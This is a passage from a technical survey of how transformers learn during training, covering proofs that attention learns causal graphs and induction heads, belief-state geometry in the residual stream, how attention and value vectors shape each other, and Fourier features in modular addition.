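The graph splits into separate trees, one for each root. The effective length $T_{\text{eff}}$ is $T$ divided by the largest number of leaves (positions without children) in any tree. For a simple chain, it equals $T$. If every position had the same parent, $T_{\text{eff}}$ would be close to 1, because the sequence would show only what follows a single token.

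The proof also assumes that each position has at most one parent and that the last token is uniformly random. The loss contains $\log(f(s') + \epsilon)$ with a small $\epsilon$ because a token that never occurs in the sequence would otherwise make the loss infinite.

Under these assumptions, $\epsilon$, the step sizes and the stage lengths can be chosen so that, after training, every position with a parent puts at least $1 - O(1/T)$ of its attention on that parent, and the loss is within about $\log T / T_{\text{eff}}^{c\gamma}$ of its minimum, for some constant $c$.

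### From the loss to the graph

1. Approximate the prediction for small $\beta$. The second softmax is then almost linear. Writing $\hat\mu(s')$ for the frequency of $s'$ in the sequence,

   $$f(s') \approx \hat\mu(s') + \frac{\beta_0}{T}\sum_i \left(\mathbf 1[s_i = s'] - \hat\mu(s')\right) m_i.$$

The network starts by predicting each token according to how common it is. It adds a small correction that favours tokens whose positions attend to copies of $s_T$.

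2. Differentiate the loss with respect to the first layer. In a long sequence $\hat\mu$ is close to $\mu_\pi$, and averaging over all sequences gives

   $$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} \approx \frac{\beta_0}{ST}\,g_{ij}, \qquad g_{ij} = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\pi(s_i \mid s_j)}{\mu_\pi(s_i)}\right] - 1.$$

The fraction compares how often a parent with token $s_j$ has a child with token $s_i$ to how often $s_i$ occurs overall. It is the same kind of ratio as $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$ in the theory of word embeddings. The entry $g_{ij}$ is large if the tokens at $j$ and $i$ typically look like a parent and its child.

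3. Calculate the entry for the true parent. The parent has token $s$ and the child $s'$ with probability $\mu_\pi(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)$, so

   $$g_{i,p(i)} = \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\mu_\pi(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)^2}{\mu_\pi(s')}\right] - 1.$$

   This is exactly the chi-squared mutual information between $s_i$ and $s_{p(i)}$, conditional on $\pi$. For two variables $Y$ and $Z$, the chi-squared mutual information is

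   $$I_{\chi^2}(Y;Z) = \sum_{y,z}\frac{P(y,z)^2}{P(y)P(z)} - 1.$$

   It is zero if they are independent and positive otherwise. Conditioning on $\pi$ means calculating it separately for each table and then averaging.

4. Show that every other entry is smaller. For a position $j$ that is neither $i$ nor its parent, $g_{ij}$ does not equal the information between $i$ and $j$, although Nichani and colleagues summarise their result as if it did. But the inequality $2uv \le u^2 + v^2$ gives

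   $$g_{ij} \le \tfrac12 I_{\chi^2}(s_i; s_{p(i)} \mid \pi) + \tfrac12 I_{\chi^2}(s_i; s_j \mid \pi).$$

The data processing inequality states that if $W$ affects $Z$ only through $Y$, then $W$ cannot carry more information about $Z$ than $Y$ does. Any dependence between $s_j$ and $s_i$ passes through the parent, so the parent is at least as informative as a grandparent, a sibling or any other earlier position. The lower limit on transition probabilities makes the parent strictly more informative. Each extra link in the tree multiplies the bound on the information by at most $1-\gamma$, and the parent's entry exceeds every other entry by at least $\gamma^3/2S$.

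This argument does not cover $j = i$, because a token always carries complete information about itself. In that case, $g_{ii} = \mathbb E\left[\sum_s \pi(s \mid s)\right] - 1$, which is zero because the transition probabilities average $1/S$.

5. Follow the updates. Taking the softmax into account, each score changes in proportion to

   $$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} \approx \frac{\beta_0}{ST}\,a_{ij}\left(g_{ij} - \sum_k a_{ik}\,g_{ik}\right).$$

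A score rises if its entry is above the attention-weighted average for that position. The parent has the largest entry, so its score keeps rising. Its lead grows at every step because it also has the largest attention weight. For a root, all the entries are zero, so its attention stays spread out.

6. Train the second layer. The gradient for $\beta$ is approximately a combination of other information measures, which cannot be negative, and Nichani and colleagues show that $\beta$ grows to the order of $\log T_{\text{eff}}$. The last position then attends mainly to positions whose parent has the token $s_T$, and the output approximates $\pi(\cdot \mid s_T)$.

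The trained network also works for tables unlike those in training, provided every transition probability is at least $\gamma/S$. It has stored the graph but not any particular probabilities.

Nichani and colleagues compare stage 1 to the Chow–Liu algorithm of 1968, which reconstructs a tree of dependencies by measuring the mutual information between every pair of variables and keeping the strongest links. Gradient descent finds the same links without calculating the mutual information for every pair.

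### A chain with two tokens

In a chain of tokens where +1 and −1 are equally common and each token differs from its parent with probability 0.1, the correlation between a token and its parent is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Each further step back multiplies the correlation by 0.8, so the correlation with the grandparent is 0.64. The chi-squared information here is the square of the correlation, which is 0.64 for the parent and 0.41 for the grandparent, in the order that the data processing inequality requires.

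This chain simplifies the task because the flip probability never changes, so the network could store it in the weights and would have nothing to estimate from the sequence. The fixed probability also breaks the assumption that transition probabilities average $1/S$, which would be one half here. If $\rho$ is the correlation between parent and child, the fraction in step 2 is $1 + \rho s_i s_j$, so the entry for a position $k$ steps back is $\rho \times \rho^k$. The entry for the position itself ($k = 0$) is 0.8, more than the parent's 0.64 ($k = 1$), so gradient descent would favour each position attending to itself over its parent. This would lead the network to repeat the last token, which is usually right in a chain that rarely flips.

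To satisfy the assumptions, let half the sequences flip with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9, so that $\rho$ is either 0.8 or −0.8.

| Position attended to | Chi-squared information | Gradient entry, flip probability always 0.1 | Gradient entry, flip probability 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Parent | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Grandparent | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0 |
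| Great-grandparent | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The grandparent's entry is zero because a token usually equals its grandparent both in sequences that rarely flip and in sequences that usually flip. Equal tokens look like a parent and child in the first kind of sequence but not in the second, so the two contributions cancel. The great-grandparent has a larger entry than the grandparent despite carrying less information about the token, so the entries can be a poor measure of information.

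At position 4, attention starts at 0.25 on each of the four positions, and the average entry is 0.26. The scores of the parent and the great-grandparent both rise at first, but the parent's rises about two and a half times as fast. As attention moves to the parent, the average rises, and once it passes 0.41 the great-grandparent's score starts to fall. The parent's entry is 0.23 larger than the great-grandparent's, while the general bound guarantees a gap of only about 0.002.

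### Induction heads as a special case

If $p(i) = i-1$, stage 1 turns the first layer into a previous-token head. After stage 2, the last position attends to every token that followed an earlier copy of its own token, which completes the induction circuit. If A was followed by B three times and by C once, the prediction after another A is about 75% B and 25% C.

Nothing in the proof is specific to the previous position. If each token depended on the one five places back, the first layer would learn to attend five places back. The theory therefore identifies the relation in the data that produces the head and predicts what would form if that relation changed.

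Alberto Bietti and colleagues had argued in 2023, without a full proof, that a few gradient steps produce an approximate induction head in a modified transformer. They assumed an alphabet much larger than the context, whereas Nichani and colleagues need a sequence long enough for every token to recur many times. Ordinary text doesn't meet that condition, since most words in the vocabulary never appear in a given passage.

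The loss hardly changes during stage 1 because $\beta$ is tiny, which keeps the predictions close to the token frequencies even while the first layer learns the whole graph. The loss then falls in stage 2. Transformers trained normally can also have such plateaus. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Benjamin Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on similar sequences and found long plateaus separated by sudden drops. When each token depended on the previous two, the networks first predicted from the frequencies of single tokens, then pairs, then triples. The theorem shows how a network can make progress during a plateau, but it can't be used to predict how long one lasts, because the researchers decide when stage 2 begins.

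### Experiments without the simplifications

The disentangled transformers in the experiments started with all weights at zero and had no blocks fixed in advance. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens and sequences of length 20, the first layer learned the graph whether it was a chain, a set of pairs or random. For 20 random graphs with a vocabulary of three tokens, the average attention from a position to its parent was 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs.

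These experiments also go beyond the theorem because the researchers mostly drew transition probabilities from a distribution that puts most of the weight on a few tokens, so many probabilities were close to zero.

They also trained standard transformers with two attention layers, one head in each, and an MLP in between. The heads added their outputs to a shared residual stream. The first layer's attention, averaged over 1,024 sequences, again looked approximately like the graph. With the random graph, though, roots seemed to attend to the first token, while the theorem predicts that they spread their attention evenly. The researchers show this comparison in plots and don't measure how closely the two match.

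This is encouraging, but the standard transformers were still small and had fixed random embeddings. Their residual stream had 30 dimensions, enough to represent each of the 10 tokens and 20 positions separately. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions.

The theorem doesn't cover the case where each token depends on two or three earlier ones, its parents. In that case, a disentangled transformer with one head per parent in each layer learned to use a different head for each parent. The heads needed slightly different random starting weights, because identical heads would receive identical updates.

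### What each simplification makes possible

Most of these simplifications are standard. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all theoretical work on transformer training merges the query and key matrices, and that most recent work uses the population loss. Researchers also commonly fix some of the weights during training.

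With a merged matrix that acts only on positions, every pair of positions has its own adjustable score. Changing one score doesn't affect the others, so the proof can be done one position at a time. With separate query and key matrices, changing one position's key would affect its score with every later position. But the merged matrix also means that the network has to learn the previous-token pattern separately at every position.

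Because the layers train in stages, $\beta$ stays at $\beta_0$ while the first layer trains. The entries $g_{ij}$ are therefore practically constant, and the parent's entry remains the largest throughout. If both layers trained together, the predictions would change as the second layer grew, and so would the first layer's gradient.

The starting weights simplify the algebra, but they also allow the first layer to learn. Its gradient is proportional to $\beta_0$, so in the reduced network it would learn nothing if $\beta_0$ were zero. The network begins with a weak version of the matching step and a perfect version of the copying step. Singh and colleagues found that the interaction between these two steps and the previous-token step makes induction heads form suddenly, but the theorem leaves out most of that interaction.

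The population gradient has no sampling noise. With a finite batch, the parent's lead would have to be large enough to stand out from chance differences between sequences, and the proof doesn't establish how many sequences that takes.

The bound on the loss is also very weak at realistic sequence lengths. It is proportional to $(\log^2 T/T_{\text{eff}})^{\gamma/24}$, which is still about 0.84 for a chain of a million tokens with $\gamma = 0.5$. The proof is more informative about which scores grow than about how well the network predicts.

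### Later proofs

In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) extend the result to tokens with several parents. Their transformer has several heads and a special feed-forward layer, and its attention scores depend on the distance between positions, so it learns each distance only once. They also drop the condition that the last token is uniformly random. They prove that the feed-forward layer first selects a set of parents, then each head concentrates on one of them, and finally the second attention layer strengthens. A modified form of chi-squared information determines which parents the network selects, so the link between information and attention does not require a single parent.

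Training all the layers together is harder to analyse. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) study this case for a task much like that of Singh and colleagues, with random vectors in place of the characters and labels. Rotating all the vectors of either kind leaves their distribution unchanged, so the population gradient must have the same symmetry. A matrix block that every rotation leaves unchanged must be a multiple of the identity. The researchers use this to prove that if the network starts with zero weights, its $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the number of entries in each vector, stay in a 19-dimensional space throughout training.

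This does not yet prove that an induction head forms. In experiments by Muşat and colleagues, only three of the 19 numbers became large, one for each of the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues had identified. Training only those three gave almost the same loss curve. The reduction from 19 numbers to three rests on these experiments, not on a proof. For this smaller system, Muşat and colleagues prove that the three always emerge in the same order and that the time this takes grows with the square of the context length.

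Zhang and colleagues train the value matrix together with the merged query-key matrix, but in a single layer whose attention depends only on position. They train the network to match a model that averages the inputs at certain fixed positions and transforms the result. They prove that after $t$ steps the loss is within a constant times $1/t$ of its minimum, and that this gap cannot shrink at a faster rate.

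Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, replace the population gradient with finite batches and allow more than two layers. Their network has to multiply a secret subset of $k$ inputs, each +1 or −1. The calculation forms a tree in which each step multiplies two earlier results. The training data first includes all the intermediate results, then omits them one level of the tree at a time, so that successive layers learn to compute them internally. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the length of the input. To stop errors building up, they use a special attention mask and gates between layers, and round the weights to whole numbers after each update. They still train essentially one layer per stage.

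In all of this work, the pattern of dependence stays fixed during training, so the network can store it in its weights. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which transformers learn to select the right causal structure for each sequence at inference time.

The merged query-key matrix has been harder to remove, and Muşat and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all keep it. The proofs that start from zero weights could not simply split it into separate query and key matrices. Each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor, so if both started at zero, neither would change.

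## How attention scores and value vectors change each other during training

The causal graph stayed the same in every sequence, but other useful variables, such as beliefs, change with every token. A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states that the source of a sequence might be in. Researchers have found beliefs represented as recognisable shapes in the residual stream, and one group has tried to explain how training produces them by studying how attention scores and value vectors change each other.

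### Beliefs as shapes in the residual stream

Suppose a source repeats a three-token cycle of 0, 1, and a random bit. An observer who joins partway through and sees 0 1 can work out that the random bit comes next. If the observer sees 1 0 instead, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next token has a 50% chance of being 0 in both cases, but the observer's beliefs about the source's position in the cycle differ, and so do the predictions further ahead. The token after next is certain to be 0 after 0 1, but has only a 25% chance of being 0 after 1 0.

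If $p$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$, then seeing $x$ changes the belief to

$$p' = \frac{p\,T^{(x)}}{p\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. A source of this kind is a hidden Markov model. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

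Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on a three-state source whose possible beliefs form a fractal inside this triangle. A linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream recovered the fractal, including on held-out data. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the map sent every point to the centre. In another source they used, many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. There, distances between the network's vectors matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

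A hand-built transformer solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so gradient descent must favour the linear arrangement for some reason. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these vectors to perform Bayesian updates.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) followed the geometry through training in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They combined five independent sources into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs need only 10 in total. The trained network's activations had 95% of their variance in 11 dimensions. When they replaced some tokens with random ones, separate beliefs no longer gave the best predictions. The activations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps, and expanded later if there was enough noise.

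*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) measured how well a probe could recover the beliefs during much longer runs. In 16 small transformers, the probe's error fell smoothly over 10 million steps, along with the prediction loss. Farrugia-Roberts claims only that the two trends are correlated. He continued one run to 100 million steps, and the probe's error eventually rose a little and began to level off. The network may have been approaching something slightly different from the exact beliefs, which a transformer of finite size can't compute.

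Pretrained language models can also form such geometry from a prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context (2026)* reports that linear probes recovered the beliefs from Qwen3.5-9B when the prompt was just a sequence of tokens from a hidden Markov model.

### Evidence about a common cause

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) gives stronger evidence that networks use their beliefs. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens in random order. One token in each group was a cause with two possible values, and the other two were effects. Each effect matched the cause with a fixed probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the group's vocabulary.

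At 0.8, seeing one positive effect makes a positive cause 80% likely, and seeing two makes it 94% likely. If the effects disagree, the probability returns to 50%. The networks came close to these probabilities. They also did fairly well with a vocabulary for which they had never been trained to predict the cause from both effects.

Only one attention head in each network was useful, and it roughly averaged the tokens. Positive effects moved the residual stream one way along a belief direction and negative effects moved it the other way, so opposing effects cancelled out. The average alone couldn't distinguish one positive effect from two, but the final normalisation step could. When the head averaged two effects, parts of the vectors that identify the variables cancelled, which made the resulting vector shorter. Rescaling it to a standard length then enlarged its component along the belief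 direction. With the held-out combinations, the vector shrank only 67% as much, so the networks' confidence was too low.

Mohammadpour and Franke then moved the residual stream along the belief direction. The predictions for the cause and for the other effect changed together by about as much as Bayes's rule requires, so the variable works as a belief in the finished networks. But they analysed only the checkpoint with the best predictions for each network, so the study does not show how the belief direction or the averaging formed.

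### One gradient step

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) starts with a single attention head. Position $i$ receives $g_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, the sum of the value vectors weighted by attention. The error signal $u_i = \partial L/\partial g_i$ is the direction in which moving $g_i$ would raise the loss fastest. For next-token prediction, it equals the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct token, passed back through the output matrix.

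They define the compatibility of a value vector with the error as $b_{ij} = u_i\cdot v_j$. The name is a little misleading, because high compatibility is harmful: the value vector points in the direction that raises the loss. Putting more attention on position $j$ also takes attention from the others. Differentiating the softmax therefore compares each compatibility with the average:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\Big(b_{ij} - \sum_k a_{ik}b_{ik}\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i a_{ij}u_i.$$

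Gradient descent subtracts these gradients, so an attention score falls when its value vector is more compatible with the error than average and rises when the vector is less compatible. Each value vector moves against the errors of the positions that attend to it, weighted by how much they attend.

Suppose one position attends equally to two others, whose values are the single numbers 1 and −1, so its output is 0. The error signal is 1, which means the output should be lower, and the step size is 1.

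| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Attention before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value before | 1 | −1 |
| Compatibility (average 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Change in score | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Change in value | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Attention after | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Value after | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The output becomes $0.27 \times 0.5 - 0.73 \times 1.5$, or about −0.96. Changing only the attention would have moved it to −0.46, and changing only the values to −0.5.

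In this first step the two effects add up, because equal attention moves both values by the same amount. They begin to interact in the next step. If the error signal were still 1, the second value would move by 0.73 and the first by 0.27. The second position's advantage over the first would then grow, and its score would rise again.

### The feedback loop

Agarwal and colleagues argue that this loop produces specialised value vectors. When a value vector reduces a position's error, the position attends to it more. The position's error then has more influence on the vector, and the vector becomes more useful to that position.

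Specialisation requires at least two positions with different needs. Suppose one attending position has an error signal of 1 and another has −1, and both can attend to the same two values, $-w$ and $w$. Let $\delta$ be the first attending position's score for $-w$ minus its score for $w$, and let the other have the opposite preference. While $w$ and $\delta$ are small and the errors stay constant, gradient flow gives

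$$\dot w = \tfrac12\delta, \qquad \dot\delta = w.$$

If $w$ and $\delta$ both start at exactly zero, nothing changes. The errors pull each value equally in opposite directions, and because the values are identical, shifting attention toward either position would not reduce the error. From a small random start, $w$ and $\delta$ soon grow together exponentially at a rate of about 0.71, much like the embeddings and the readout in the verb agreement example. Tiny initial differences determine which value is eventually used for which position.

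All of this treats the scores and values as free parameters, each of which can move without the others. In a transformer, every value vector comes from the same matrix, $v_j = W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is the input at position $j$. Agarwal and colleagues also derive the gradient for this matrix, and it implies that one step of size $\eta$ changes the value vector at $j$ by

$$\Delta v_j = -\eta\sum_k (x_k\cdot x_j)\sum_i a_{ik}u_i.$$

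A value vector therefore also changes because of errors involving other positions with similar inputs. Two positions with identical inputs must have identical value vectors, so they could never have had the values 1 and −1. Scores are similarly constrained because they come from shared query and key matrices. The simple loop describes training exactly only in special cases, such as when the inputs are orthogonal unit vectors and the scores can change independently.

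### The comparison with expectation–maximization

Expectation–maximization (EM) is a standard method for fitting models with hidden categories, such as clusters of points. It repeats two steps. The first calculates how responsible each cluster is for each point, and the second moves each cluster's centre to the average of the points, weighted by those responsibilities. Agarwal and colleagues compare attention weights to the responsibilities and value vectors to the centres.

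They call the comparison with EM interpretive and have not derived an objective like EM's, which is guaranteed to improve with every update. The value vectors respond to errors instead of data points, and training changes the attention scores and value vectors at the same time. EM also uses a point's observed position to determine which cluster is responsible for it, whereas a head has to set its attention weights before the next token is known.

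Their main experiment used a "sticky" Markov chain, a sequence of eight symbols in which each symbol repeats with probability 0.3 and otherwise tends to change to a nearby one. A single attention head received noisy vectors that identified the previous symbol. They compared ordinary gradient descent with an "EM-like" schedule over 1,000 steps, using five random seeds.

| | EM-like schedule | Ordinary training |
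|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 1.970 | 2.058 |
| Entropy of predictions | 1.998 | 2.077 |
| Accuracy | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| Steps to reach a loss of 2.058 | 430 | 1,000 |

The lowest possible entropy is 1.829, ignoring the noise. The paper gives these values in bits, but they appear to be nats, since uniform guessing among eight symbols has an entropy of 3 bits, or 2.079 nats. Ordinary training had therefore closed only about 8% of the gap between uniform guessing and the theoretical minimum, while the EM-like schedule had closed about 44%. This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that both methods converge to similar solutions.

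The EM-like schedule also updates everything at once from a single gradient, rather than alternating between two steps. It uses a learning rate of 0.1 for the value matrix instead of 0.01. The experiment shows that this larger rate helped a slow run, but without a run that raised the other learning rates by the same factor, it provides little evidence about whether training resembles EM.

### Which variable the loop produces

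The two gradient formulas hold for any data and any loss that depends on the head's output, so they apply equally to a head learning to track a belief and to one memorising noise. In their smaller simulation, Agarwal and colleagues gave a head five random inputs with random labels, so there was nothing to infer. Over about 100 steps the attention still became concentrated, and the value vectors moved together. The paper describes this movement as an emerging low-dimensional structure, although the vectors had only two dimensions to begin with.

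To derive a particular variable, one must calculate the average compatibility for a particular source of data. The proof for hidden causal graphs includes this calculation for a score update of the same form. Agarwal and colleagues do not calculate it for a hidden Markov model, so the fractal and the belief direction have not been derived.

Agarwal and colleagues claim that belief geometry requires content-based routing, in which the information a position receives depends on what the other positions contain. This claim can be checked against other networks, and they use it to explain results from a companion paper. In those results, transformers tracked a hidden state with an average error of 0.049 bits and Mamba, a newer type of sequence model, with an error of 0.031, while LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, had an error of 0.416. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that similar gradient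 rules apply to any network with content-based routing, but have proved them only for softmax attention.

Two of the earlier studies show that content-based routing isn't a general requirement for forming beliefs. Shai and colleagues repeated their experiment with LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks, and could read the beliefs about all five sources linearly from every network they tested. In Mohammadpour and Franke's transformers, the attention pattern that combines the evidence depends only on position, which Agarwal and colleagues' definition of content-based routing excludes. The tasks differ, though, and some may well require content-based routing.

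### Whether attention settles first or last

Agarwal and colleagues say that attention often stabilises early, while the value vectors keep improving. In the companion experiments, the attention patterns looked fixed late in training, but the value vectors kept spreading out along a curve and the predicted probabilities became more accurate.

The gradients allow attention to nearly stop changing while the value vectors continue to change. With two positions, the gradient for the first score is $a_1a_2(b_1-b_2)$, where $a_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$ and $b_i$ is that position's compatibility. Once attention is 99% on one position, this gradient is only about 1% of the difference in compatibility, while the value vector there still receives 99% of the error signal. Attention also stops changing if all the compatibilities become equal.

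A later analysis seems to say the opposite. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, trained a one-layer transformer to recognise whether a string contains a particular symbol. Strings could be any length, and half of them contained the symbol. The network computes

$$f = \sum_i \beta_i\gamma_i - 1,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the share of attention on symbol $i$ and $\beta_i$ is that symbol's output weight. The correct answer is 1 if the target symbol is present and −1 if it is not. A good solution gives the target an output weight of 2, gives the others 0, and attends almost entirely to the target whenever it appears.

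If all the output weights start at zero, the network always outputs −1. Moving attention from one symbol to another doesn't change the output, so the attention gradient is zero. In Agarwal and colleagues' terms, every compatibility equals the average. The errors all come from strings that contain the target. The target is more common in those strings than any other symbol, so its output weight rises fastest. Attending to the target lowers the loss only after this happens.

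Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that the order can decide whether training succeeds. If the network starts with uniform attention and takes one attention step before training its output weights, it fails for at least one possible target symbol, whatever the starting output weights and step size. If it takes one output step, then one attention step, and then trains the output weights again, the loss can get as low as desired for every target. They also compared these schedules from random starting weights on other tasks:

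| Task | All weights together | Attention, then output | Output, attention, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains one symbol | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Even number of switches between two letters | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Pairs of tokens from the context | 100% | 26% | 100% |
| Contains both of two symbols | 99% | 91% | 93% |

The percentages are test accuracies. Most schedules used a single attention step, but the last task used several.

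Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, find a similar order for natural text. They study attention-only transformers with a merged query-key matrix and train all the weights together from very small starting values. After $s$ steps of size $\eta$, the leading terms have these approximate sizes:

$$\text{output: } s\eta, \qquad \text{values: } \tfrac12 s^2\eta^2, \qquad \text{query-key: } \tfrac18 s^4\eta^4.$$

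Each of the three coefficients multiplies a fixed matrix of statistics from the text. The gradients determine the order in which the weights learn. The output weights can start learning which token follows which immediately. The gradient for the values contains the output weights as a factor, so it starts out tiny, and the gradient for the query-key matrix contains both the output weights and the values. If $s\eta$ is 0.05, the coefficients are 0.05 for the output weights, about 0.001 for the values and less than one millionth for the query-key matrix.

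Unlike the general gradient formulas, this result identifies which statistics enter the weights. The output weights reflect how often one token follows another, and the value weights also reflect which tokens tend to appear earlier in the context. The theorem is weaker for attention, because the error it allows in the query-key matrix is more than a hundred times the leading coefficient. The evidence for that matrix's exact form comes mainly from experiments, where Im and colleagues found that it closely matched trained weights.

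The disagreement is partly about what "early" means. Agarwal and colleagues describe when attention stops changing, and the other two analyses describe when it starts. Both descriptions can hold for one run. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's task with two letters, attention started slightly after the output weights and finished before them. With the single target symbol and an alphabet of 50, attention began to move noticeably at about step 31 and was nearly settled by step 127, at about the same time as the output weights. Han and Ghoshdastidar count the value matrix as part of the output, so their successful schedule first forms rough values, then forms attention, and then refines the values while attention stays fixed. Agarwal and colleagues describe this last stage.

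Researchers also disagree about the beginning of training. Agarwal and colleagues chose a larger learning rate for the values because they say value gradients are usually smaller than attention gradients early on. Im and colleagues' result implies the reverse when training starts from very small weights. The starting weights may explain the difference, since changing the attention scores affects the output from the first step if the values already differ.

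That may also be why the task with two target symbols is an exception. Training attention alone reached 94% there, slightly better than the output-first schedule. Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads for this task, and suggest that with random output weights, some heads already favoured a target symbol by chance. Large models have many heads, so the training order may matter less for them. Nobody has worked out how many heads a model needs for attention-first training to succeed.

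## Modular addition: from features found in the weights to a proof of their growth

The gradient formulas for attention scores and value vectors do not specify which variable a network forms. For modular addition, researchers first found the variable by examining trained networks and later derived from the data why it grows.

Addition modulo $p$ gives the remainder after dividing $x+y$ by $p$. With $p = 23$, adding 15 and 12 gives 27, which leaves a remainder of 4. Counting past 22 returns to 0, as a clock returns to 1 after 12. There are only $23^2 = 529$ input pairs, so researchers can train a network on some and test it on all the rest.

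### Grokking and the waves in the weights

Networks trained on such tasks often show grokking, a long delay between fitting the training pairs and getting other pairs right. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022. In the version that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023, a one-layer transformer learns addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) repeated this with five random seeds. The loss on the held-out pairs did not drop sharply until about a third of the way through 60,000 passes over the training data, and all five models ended with 100% accuracy. In *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026), 40,000 passes took only 3.7 minutes on a single graphics processor.

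Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network computes. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts, the embedding turns each number into a rotation around a circle, and the network combines two rotations using trigonometric identities. A number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos\omega a, \sin\omega a)$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. One of the identities is

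$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b.$$

The sum of the two angles wraps around the circle the same way $a+b$ wraps around $p$. Weights that follow such waves are called Fourier features, after the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves. For $p = 23$, a list of 23 weights is a constant plus 11 waves, each with a size and a phase (how far the wave is shifted).

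The months formed a circle in word embeddings because nearby months occur together more often. In modular addition, every pair of numbers occurs equally often, so the waves have to come from the labels.

### How the finished network adds

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study a network simple enough to follow from its random start. It has no attention, and each of its $M$ neurons has one input weight $\theta_m(x)$ for every number and one output weight $\xi_m(j)$ for every possible answer. The score for answer $j$ is

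$$f_j(x,y) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \xi_m(j)\;\mathrm{act}\big(\theta_m(x)+\theta_m(y)\big),$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The activation function, $\mathrm{act}$, is ReLU in most of the experiments, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the theory it is the square.

They trained 512 neurons on all 529 pairs with $p = 23$. Training on every pair leaves nothing to test generalisation with, but it makes the weights easier to interpret. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency:

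$$\theta_m(j) \approx \alpha\cos(\omega j + \phi), \qquad \xi_m(j) \approx \beta\cos(\omega j + \psi).$$

The sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were similar across neurons, while the frequency and the phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ varied. All 11 frequencies were present, and within each frequency the phases were spread evenly around the circle. In every neuron, the output phase was twice the input phase, $\psi = 2\phi$. Earlier researchers had found that each neuron has a single frequency and that its output phase is double its input phase. He et al. add an exact account of how the neurons combine.

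With the square as the activation, the doubled phase is easy to explain. Squaring $\theta(x)+\theta(y)$ produces a wave in $x+y$ with phase $2\phi$. Multiplying this by the output weights gives a term $\cos(\omega(x+y-j) + 2\phi - \psi)$, which peaks at the correct answer, $j = x+y$, only if $\psi = 2\phi$. The neuron then contributes

$$a\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(\omega(x+y-j)) + 2\cos(\omega j + 2\phi) + \cos(\omega(x+y+j)+4\phi)\Big]$$

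to the score of answer $j$, where $a = \alpha^2\beta$ is the neuron's overall strength. The last two terms in the brackets are errors, because they favour answers that depend on the neuron's own phase.

Several neurons with the same frequency can cancel these errors. For example, three neurons of equal strength can have phases of 0°, 60° and 120°. Doubling the phases gives 0°, 120° and 240°, and three equal waves with those shifts sum to zero. Quadrupling them gives 0°, 240° and 480°. Since 480° is equivalent to 120°, these are the same three shifts, and the other error also cancels. The first term doesn't contain the phase, so it adds up across the neurons.

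A single frequency is still unreliable because of the squared cosine in front. For two inputs that are 11 apart, this factor is only about 0.005 at frequency 1, so the neurons at that frequency barely respond, while at frequency 2 it is 0.98. Adding all 11 frequencies solves this problem. It also sharpens the peak, since the waves $\cos(\omega_k z)$ add up to 11 when $z$ is a multiple of 23 and to $-\tfrac12$ otherwise.

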